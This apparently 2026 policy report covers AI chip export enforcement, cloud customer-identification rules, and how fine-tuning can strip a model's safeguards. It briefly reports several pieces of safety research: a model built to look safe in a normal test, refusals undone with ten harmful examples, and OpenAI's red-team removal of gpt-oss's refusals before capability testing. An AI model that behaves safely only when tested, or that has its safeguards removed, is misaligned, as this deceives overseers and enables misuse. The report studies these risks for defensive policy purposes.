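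Regional rates are less reliable. The unfavorable share in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50%, but only about 16 of the new checks took place there, so a few cases could explain the change. Following up on violations is a problem for arms exports too. The State Department has reported three end-use violations to Congress since 2019, but GAO found that the department could not show whether it had assessed most of the known incidents against the legal reporting criteria.

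### Why the checks don't give a diversion rate

BIS argues that its checks work, citing bad results in almost 20% of those related to Russia and Belarus. Most of these results were "unverified", which may mean only that an officer couldn't get into a building. Even if every one were a case of diversion, the figure wouldn't show that 20% of exports are diverted, because BIS deliberately inspects shipments that look risky.

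Suppose that a share $h$ of shipments looks risky, that buyers divert a share $d_H$ of those, and that they divert a share $d_L$ of the rest. The overall diversion rate is

$$D=h\,d_H+(1-h)\,d_L$$

Inspecting only risky-looking shipments measures $d_H$, the share of those shipments that are diverted, but not $d_L$, the share of all other shipments that are diverted. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of shipments look risky and 20% of those are diverted. The overall diversion rate is then about 0.3% if $d_L$ is 0.1%, but about 5.2% if $d_L$ is 5%. The higher rate would be possible if competent smugglers made their shipments look ordinary. BIS would see the same inspection results in both cases.

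BIS's checks aren't a consistent sample of risky shipments. The Inspector General's staff interviewed the eight specialists who chose the checks related to Russia and Belarus. Most did not say they used the official criteria, and one wasn't familiar with them. One specialist searched shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. The auditors concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance.

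Some random inspections would help BIS estimate how often chips are diverted. If officers visited 300 randomly chosen chip shipments and found every one in place, BIS could be 95% confident that the true diversion rate was below about 1%. These visits would use up a sixth of a year's checks, and BIS would probably catch fewer offenders in the meantime. BIS has already rejected a more modest proposal from the auditors to work out how many high-risk shipments it should inspect, saying that a target number would encourage rushed visits.

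### Estimates of the smuggled total

Researchers outside government have tried to estimate the scale of smuggling from court cases, press investigations and trade records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
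| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The research group reached it by combining two methods. One starts from publicly alleged cases of diversion and adjusts them for errors and for smuggling that nobody has noticed. In simplified form,

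$$S=\frac{a\,N}{d}$$

where $N$ is the alleged amount (about 282,000 H100-equivalents), $a$ the share of it that really reached China, and $d$ the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Nobody knows $d$. Epoch AI assumed a range from 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10%, every confirmed chip stands for ten smuggled ones, and at 80% for only 1.25.

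The other method multiplies the estimated number of sellers of smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. Its median estimate was 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

The Super Micro prosecution and the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that denies wrongdoing, make up nearly 90% of the alleged amount. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

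The three estimates in the table also aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on the estimate from CNAS, an American think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method for counting sellers. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) describes its range for 2024 loosely, as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Its evidence included 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, but CNAS (2025) calls the listings' stock figures patchy and probably unreliable.

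Trade records also fit the theory that Malaysia is a major route for smuggling AI chips into China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of the gap may be innocent, because customs offices classify goods differently.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total. The evidence indicates that smuggling is large, but it can't show whether the true figure is closer to 300,000 or 1.6 million.

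### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

US prosecutors describe two main types of evasion, which often occur together. A company may pose as the end user, or a genuine buyer may resell the chips through a third country. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) found both in recent prosecutions, which involved legitimate-looking companies and transit points in Southeast Asia.

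BIS calls the Super Micro case the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. In March 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The indictment covers about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro was not a defendant (Fortune, 2026).

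According to Converge Digest, the indictment alleges that the defendants used thousands of dummy servers to stage inspections, misleading Super Micro's compliance staff and US authorities. More inspections of the same kind might not have exposed the scheme.

In another case, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

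Some chips may escape pre-licence checks because the first buyer is in the United States. A sale within the country doesn't normally need an export licence, so BIS has no application to review until someone wants to send the chips abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the US that obtained advanced chips. Some of these companies then leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

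BIS's recent enforcement record, which the agency presents as a major improvement, is little evidence of how well it enforces controls on AI chips. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025. But those convicted include people who sent guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and drones to drug smugglers. BIS's two largest recent company fines, $252 million for Applied Materials and $95 million for Cadence, concerned chip-making equipment and design software.

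### Nvidia's evidence to the Senate

Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly admitted this for the first time when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards.

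Huang blamed a supply chain in which other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers and sell them to clouds and data centres. He said the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". This is plausible, but it means that a seller can vet its direct customers properly and still not know where its chips end up.

Nvidia did try to check on one customer, Megaspeed. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating the company, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia looked into shipments to Megaspeed, whose chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before they were installed, and came to suspect that Megaspeed was unwilling to have every box inspected. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

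By then Megaspeed had been a customer for about two years. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors up to November 2025, but Nvidia could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of it, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

Senators also questioned whether Nvidia was a suitable judge of this customer. Huang had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive and did not report it to Nvidia's board or the government. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator wanted the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve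 all its records and complained of intermediaries in third countries and of Chinese developers who use American chips remotely.

### What the controls cost exporters

The main burden on an honest exporter is delay. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, two days longer than in 2024. BIS notes that this was well below the statutory benchmark of 90 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) expected a new law to slow down certain licences by requiring BIS to report them to Congress, and described the bureau as "chronically understaffed".

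Exporters also have to understand rules that change often and sometimes without warning. According to GAO (2024), Commerce made its 2022 chip rules enforceable before the public had finished commenting on them, to prevent stockpiling. It later asked the industry for feedback so it could clarify them. BIS answered 35,516 calls and e-mails from exporters in fiscal year 2025, 4,755 more than in the previous year. End-use checks also add paperwork, because specialists ask the exporter for invoices, shipping documents and product specifications.

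BIS's annual report doesn't estimate the hours or sales lost to the controls. The sales at stake are large. According to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, before Commerce began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. Commerce relaxed that restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip, so not every lost sale was due to US policy.

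In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this policy could allow exports of up to one million chips.

Officials weigh these costs differently depending on the rule. BIS says its controls struck "an effective balance" between security and trade in 2025. In the same report, it says a firearms export rule from the previous administration gave markets away to foreign manufacturers without benefiting national security.

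### Location checks built into chips

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in Congress in 2025, is meant to help with enforcement by requiring exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Korea Times reports that this bill and the AI Overwatch Act, another bill on chip exports, have support from both parties.

One way to verify a location is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Because no signal travels faster than light, the distance $x$ between the server and the chip can't exceed

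$$x\le\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $t$ is the time for the round trip and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres, which includes much of Malaysia but no part of mainland China. A slow answer is harder to interpret, since the chip may be far away or the network may be congested.

This would address the main statistical weakness of end-use checks. An officer can visit only a few sites a week, so BIS has to guess the diversion rate from a few risky cases. A server could query every working chip each day, so BIS would no longer have to guess. BIS could also send officers to places where chips had stopped responding. Some of those chips would be broken, switched off or still in their boxes, and honest owners would have to explain why they weren't responding.

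The method can locate a chip but can't identify its user. Chips in a Malaysian data centre would pass the test even if a Chinese company were renting their computing power, although other rules have restricted some of these rentals since November 2026. Location checks also wouldn't work on older chips that lack the feature, and buyers may worry that a signal they can't turn off would reveal information about their data centres to others. The secret key would have to stay secret even from an owner who has the chip and plenty of time to examine it.

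### Chips and fine-tuned models compared

A provider that hosts a customer's fine-tuned model can check it much more easily than BIS can check an exported chip. The provider loses most of that advantage if the customer can download the model, as on Tinker.

| | Exported chip | Fine-tuned model the provider hosts | Fine-tuned model the customer downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Wherever the buyer takes it | The provider's servers | Wherever the customer takes it |
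| Checks before use | Licence review, very rarely a visit | Automated checks on every job at OpenAI and Microsoft | Possible until the download |
| Checks during use | A rare visit, usually after notice | Possible at any time | None by the provider |
| Response to misuse | Lists, fines, prosecution | Switch the model off | Close the account |
| Copying | Not practical | The customer never has the weights | Easy and unlimited |
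| Customer's declaration | End-user statement | Account details, sometimes a purpose | Account details, sometimes a purpose |
| Usual delay | 62 days for a licence | Minutes for automated checks | Minutes for automated checks |

A downloaded model is in one respect harder to control than a chip, because someone with one copy of its weights can make 1,000 more at almost no cost. A smuggler who wants to supply 1,000 chips has to obtain and move every one of them, which leaves invoices, customs records and empty racks.

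Both systems have trouble with intermediaries. Resellers gave barred Chinese users access to Claude, much as chips can reach Nvidia's "customers' customers' customer." If Anthropic discovers a reseller, it can at once cut off everyone using Claude through it, but the chips Megaspeed already owned kept working after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

A hostile customer can also prepare for an inspection in either system. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment resemble the model that Qi and colleagues built to look safe in a normal test. Here too the provider is in a stronger position than an export control officer, who sees one site on one day. The provider can examine the training data and the weights as well as the model's answers, repeat the test without notice, and monitor what the customer does afterwards.

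Export enforcement carries stronger penalties than fine-tuning providers can impose. A company on the Entity List needs a licence to buy from any US exporter, and a smuggler can go to prison. A fine-tuning provider can close an account, but the customer may then apply to a competitor, and providers publish no shared list of people they have turned away. Such a list would make vetting more effective, but someone falsely accused by one provider could then be rejected by others too. AI companies would need procedures for adding and removing names, similar to the legal procedures BIS has for its own lists.

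Providers could also learn from BIS's experience with targeting. Inspecting suspicious cases first makes sensible use of scarce staff and produces far fewer false alarms per real case than inspecting everyone. But a provider that audits only suspicious jobs won't know how many harmful ones it misses, so it should also audit some jobs at random. Random audits are much cheaper for a provider than for BIS because nobody has to travel.

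Measuring rare misuse would still take many audits. At the AI auditor's detection rate of 56.2%, a provider would need about 53,000 random audits without finding a harmful job to be 95% confident that fewer than one job in 10,000 was harmful. Assuming a false positive rate of 1%, people would also have to examine about 530 false alarms. A large provider could do that over a year or two, whereas BIS would need almost 29 years to make as many visits at its present pace.

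## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers who train models

Export controls restrict who can buy an advanced AI chip, but someone who can't buy one may be able to rent one over the internet. Similarly, a customer whom OpenAI or Tinker turns away can rent a server from a cloud company and fine-tune an open-weight model there without anyone screening the data. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some of those who train AI models. The identity checks would have covered many people who rent a server to fine-tune a model, but the training reports would probably have missed almost all of them.

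### A scheme borrowed from banking

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies check anyone buying enough computing power to train a frontier model, much as banks check their customers. US banks must verify who their customers are and who owns or controls them, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing power used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

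Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total computing without looking at any code or data. They can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip it has sold. But they can't easily confirm what a customer is doing, because training a model and running one both take a lot of computing, and some cloud services are built so that the provider can't read the customer's data.

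Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until one received a $500,000 penalty. Customers learned to split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer might likewise divide a project among several cloud companies, and Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may limit how much those companies can tell each other. The checks are also expensive. US financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

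Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller dangerous models, because a threshold low enough to catch them all would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. The higher threshold they propose would exclude nearly all fine-tuning.

### What the Commerce Department proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required cloud companies to identify every foreign customer, including those on free trials or using very little computing. Only the separate duty to report training depended on the kind of model.

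The proposal carried out two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting US servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Joe Biden signed the second, which added the reports on AI training, in October 2023.

The proposed rule would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. If the customer was a business, the company would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. The company could have verified this information with documents or by other means, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome. Companies would have had to keep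 the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

The rule would not have applied to an account if the customer and all its owners were "US persons", which included anyone located in the United States. A cloud company therefore wouldn't have needed to know the citizenship of an engineer in San Francisco, which was the main difficulty with the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But the rule would also have exempted anyone in the country who wanted to strip a model's safeguards.

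Because resellers were a particular concern, the proposed rule would have required US cloud companies to make their foreign resellers run the same identity checks, and to drop within 30 days any reseller they knew had failed to fix a problem. But foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies didn't count as US providers, which would have left another way around the rule.

The training reports covered large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity, for example by finding security flaws or generating disinformation. If a foreign customer trained such a model, the cloud company had 15 days to tell BIS who the customer was, when the training would start and finish, roughly how many operations it would take, and how the customer protected the model's weights. The report didn't have to describe the training data, the model's purpose or what the model would refuse to do.

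Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Someone who broke the rule wilfully could be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

### From $270,672 to $171.7 million

BIS estimated that the rule would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate counts 25 cloud companies, and the high one adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing. The table spreads one-off costs over ten years at a 7% discount rate, which gives a slightly higher minimum than BIS's headline figure.

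| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies potentially affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per company per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Checking customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the identification programme | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certificates to BIS | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Start-up costs, spread over ten years | $41,208 | $5.6 million |
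| Total per year | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

The low estimate is hard to believe. It assumes that 20 companies would have to set up new checks and that each would gain 100 customers a year to verify, for a total of 2,000. But BIS says four large companies dominate the market, and any one of them could easily gain more than 2,000 new foreign customers a year.

BIS assumed that each new account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, which would cost about $39. That is a small cost for a company renting hundreds of chips, but it is more than twice the $17.42 that the Canadian researchers paid for a whole fine-tuning job. Automated checks would presumably cost less. BIS didn't estimate customers' own time or the sales that US companies might lose, and it said it lacked the data to value the benefits precisely.

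### Objections from the public

The proposal discusses public comments from 2021, when BIS asked for early views on the identity checks and received 21 responses. The comments don't address the training reports, which were added later.

Some commenters thought the checks would fail because skilled hackers know how to avoid them. Anthropic's experience with resellers and stolen keys supports this objection, although a check can still stop careless offenders and leave records for investigators. Others expected foreign customers to move to cloud companies based elsewhere if the US government started restricting accounts. Most commenters expected the rule to be a burden, and several cited European and Californian privacy law.

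BIS responded by letting each company design checks to suit its own size and risks. Companies could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good programme for detecting abuse, although some commenters had opposed exemptions as contrary to the purpose of the 2021 order. Companies could not get an exemption from the training reports.

### The law in December 2026

BIS doesn't appear to have finalised the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect training reports. The revocation didn't cover Trump's 2021 order, so BIS could still finish the part on identity checks.

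Congress has considered a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reported in June that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, had introduced the bill. It relies on companies to notice misuse and then choose to report a paying customer. It would be most useful for companies that already want to report but worry about the legal consequences.

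The government has acted more forcefully on chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the interim rule of November 2026 is meant to stop buyers from getting around chip controls by renting in third countries. Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule narrows but doesn't entirely reverse BIS's long-standing view that renting out computing isn't an export.

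The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on large customers from China or another arms-embargoed country after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster says that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

Data centres don't have to verify every foreign customer or report what anyone trains, so the November rule replaces little of the 2024 proposal.

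### Whether the 2024 rule would have reached fine-tuning

The proposal defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which clearly includes fine-tuning. It is less clear which companies and models the reporting duty covered.

The rule applied to companies that sell infrastructure, such as rented servers, on which customers can run software they choose. OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably doesn't fit that description, because customers upload examples and OpenAI runs the training. Microsoft's Programmed Training comes closer to fitting it, because it runs a training program written by the customer. A company that sells any such infrastructure might also have had to report training it did for foreign customers through other services, since one of BIS's examples is a US company that agrees to train a model for a foreign one. On that reading,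 Microsoft could have had to report a fine-tuning job that a company selling only fine-tuning would not have to report.

BIS also never set the technical conditions for a "large" model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, depending on what the Commerce Secretary decided. The proposal suggested that the conditions might include the computing used to "pre-train" the model, before any fine-tuning. If so, a foreign hospital that spent $20 fine-tuning a very large open-weight model might have triggered a report, because the model would already have been over the threshold when the hospital downloaded it.

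If BIS had instead counted only the computing in the customer's own run, it would have received almost no reports on fine-tuning, because a typical fine-tune uses far fewer than the $10^{26}$ operations that Biden's order set as an interim threshold.

### A fine-tune measured against the thresholds

A common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

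where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on, counting repeats. Suppose that a customer fine-tunes Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That makes 15 million tokens, and

$$C\approx 6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{7})=6.3\times10^{18}$$

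Eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would finish in a little over half an hour.

Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more computing because the model has to generate the answers as well as learn from them. Generating 16 answers of 2,000 tokens each to 10,000 questions would produce 320 million tokens. Generation adds about $2N$ operations per token, which brings the total to $8ND$, or roughly $1.8\times10^{20}$ operations.

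The table shows how many times larger each threshold is than these two jobs. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about $2\times10^{25}$ operations. The last row is the EU's threshold for customers who modify a model, which is a third of the computing used to train the original model. Meta trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the same formula its original training took $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations.

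| Threshold | Operations | Supervised job | Reinforcement job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | $10^{26}$ | 16 million times | 560,000 times |
| Egan and Heim, at GPT-4's level | $2\times10^{25}$ | 3.2 million times | 110,000 times |
| EU, for Llama 3.3 | $2.1\times10^{24}$ | 330,000 times | 12,000 times |

Different assumptions would change these numbers, but even a job with 1,000 times as much data would stay below all three thresholds. The difference in cost is also large, since GPT-4's estimated $50 million is nearly three million times the $17.42 cost of the Canadian team's job.

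A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo most of a model's refusals. Under the assumptions above, training on ten examples would take a thousandth of the computing used in the supervised job, so a threshold low enough to catch this kind of attack would also catch almost every honest customer. The amount of computing is a reasonable sign that someone is building a powerful new model, but a very weak sign of what a customer has done to an existing one.

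The November 2026 rule measures processing speed instead of total operations, but a single fine-tune is small by that standard too. The rule's limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance" equals about 760 H100 chips, and the eight chips in the example are about 1% of that. But the limit applies to the total across a data centre, or across several that work as one, so a data centre with a hundred Chinese customers running fine-tunes of that size at once could presumably exceed it.

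The identity checks were therefore the part of the 2024 proposal that would have mattered most for fine-tuning. If a foreign customer rented a server, tuned a model and used it in a crime, investigators could have asked the cloud company who the customer was. The checks wouldn't have prevented the training, and they wouldn't have applied to anyone with suitable chips at home.

### The EU's rule for customers who modify a model

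The European Union puts duties on the customer who changes the model, rather than on the company that rents out the computers. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they built their models, give information to businesses that use them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

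Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a customer who modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third as much computing as the original training. If the customer can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for one of the most powerful models and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. The new provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

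Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size, so the formula compares only the number of tokens. The customer in the example would have had to train Llama 3.3 on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold, but used only 15 million. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify.

This is sensible for the hospital or the small business, which would struggle to meet duties written for AI developers. But a customer who removes a model's refusals with ten examples also stays far below the threshold. The guidelines describe the threshold as indicative, so the Commission could perhaps argue that such a small change significantly altered the model's risks. Other parts of the Act may also apply to what the customer builds with the model.

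The Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under its timetable, the Commission was to gain the power in August 2026 to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those fines could influence a company that sells a heavily modified model in Europe, but they are unlikely to deter someone who fine-tunes a model privately and never puts it on the market.

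## gpt-oss and the open-weight alternative

The benefit of rejecting a customer depends on how capable the open-weight alternatives are and how dangerous further training can make them. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that the fine-tuned model added little to the danger from models already available. Open-weight models have since improved, and by May 2026 the best of them outscored every OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune.

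### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers had usually judged an open-weight model's safety by how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change. Their team at OpenAI therefore took the attacker's role, using gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

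The team first trained away the model's refusals. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. The team then trained it further for biology and, separately, for cybersecurity.

It compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which, under its safety framework, a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get out of the public version.

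| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
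| TroubleshootingBench | Finding faults in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. It still did worse than the experts at finding faults in protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

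The hacking tests used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. The team trained the model on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Training raised the score on those by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The team also tested models on five simulated computer networks, and no model, including o3, broke into any of them without hints.

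Wallace and colleagues give two main reasons why the extra training improved the model's hacking so little. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Other methods of raising the score added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably attract attention.

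OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from open-weight models but would not substantially advance their capabilities. This finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### What the test could not show

Despite its title, the paper doesn't establish a worst case, because a skilled attacker with more time might have done better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by having several AI agents divide up the work.

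OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss intensively but tested the Chinese open-weight models without such training. Those models could presumably have improved too, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get. This bias strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A model that finds errors in a written protocol might help a novice in a laboratory, but the team didn't test any novices. And OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release. SecureBio's involvement is some reassurance about the biology scores, but the paper describes no similar outside test of the hacking results.

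The most serious limitation is the standard of comparison. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the best one already available, a series of small increases in risk can produce a very dangerous model without any developer failing the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. They warn that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" level.

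### How Epoch AI measures the gap

Epoch AI, the research group that also estimates chip smuggling, combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In its usual form, the relation is

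$$\text{score}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $k_b$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they have taken different tests.

To turn scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on day $t$ and looks for the most recent date, $s$, when the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag on that day is

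$$L(t)=t-s$$

Averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag was four months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months.

The four-month figure is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these comparisons. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate would raise the average lag to six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers focus more on the public tests.

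The same scores show that small gains added up quickly. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the highest score for an open-weight model rose from 142.2 to 151.6, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, although no single release raised it by as much as four points. Open-weight models also passed o3, the closed model in OpenAI's test. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, compared with 147.3 for o3, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

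### Models that nobody outside the company can use

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. For example, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but Anthropic announced it on 7 April and then gave it only to selected partners. Measuring Anthropic's lead from the announcement would understate it by at least six weeks. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back even stronger models in July, partly because of legal uncertainty, but offers no direct evidence.

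The estimated lag also depends on whether one looks at past releases or forecasts future ones. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, matched American models from 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But it predicts that Chinese models, if their scores keep following the current trend, will match Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months.

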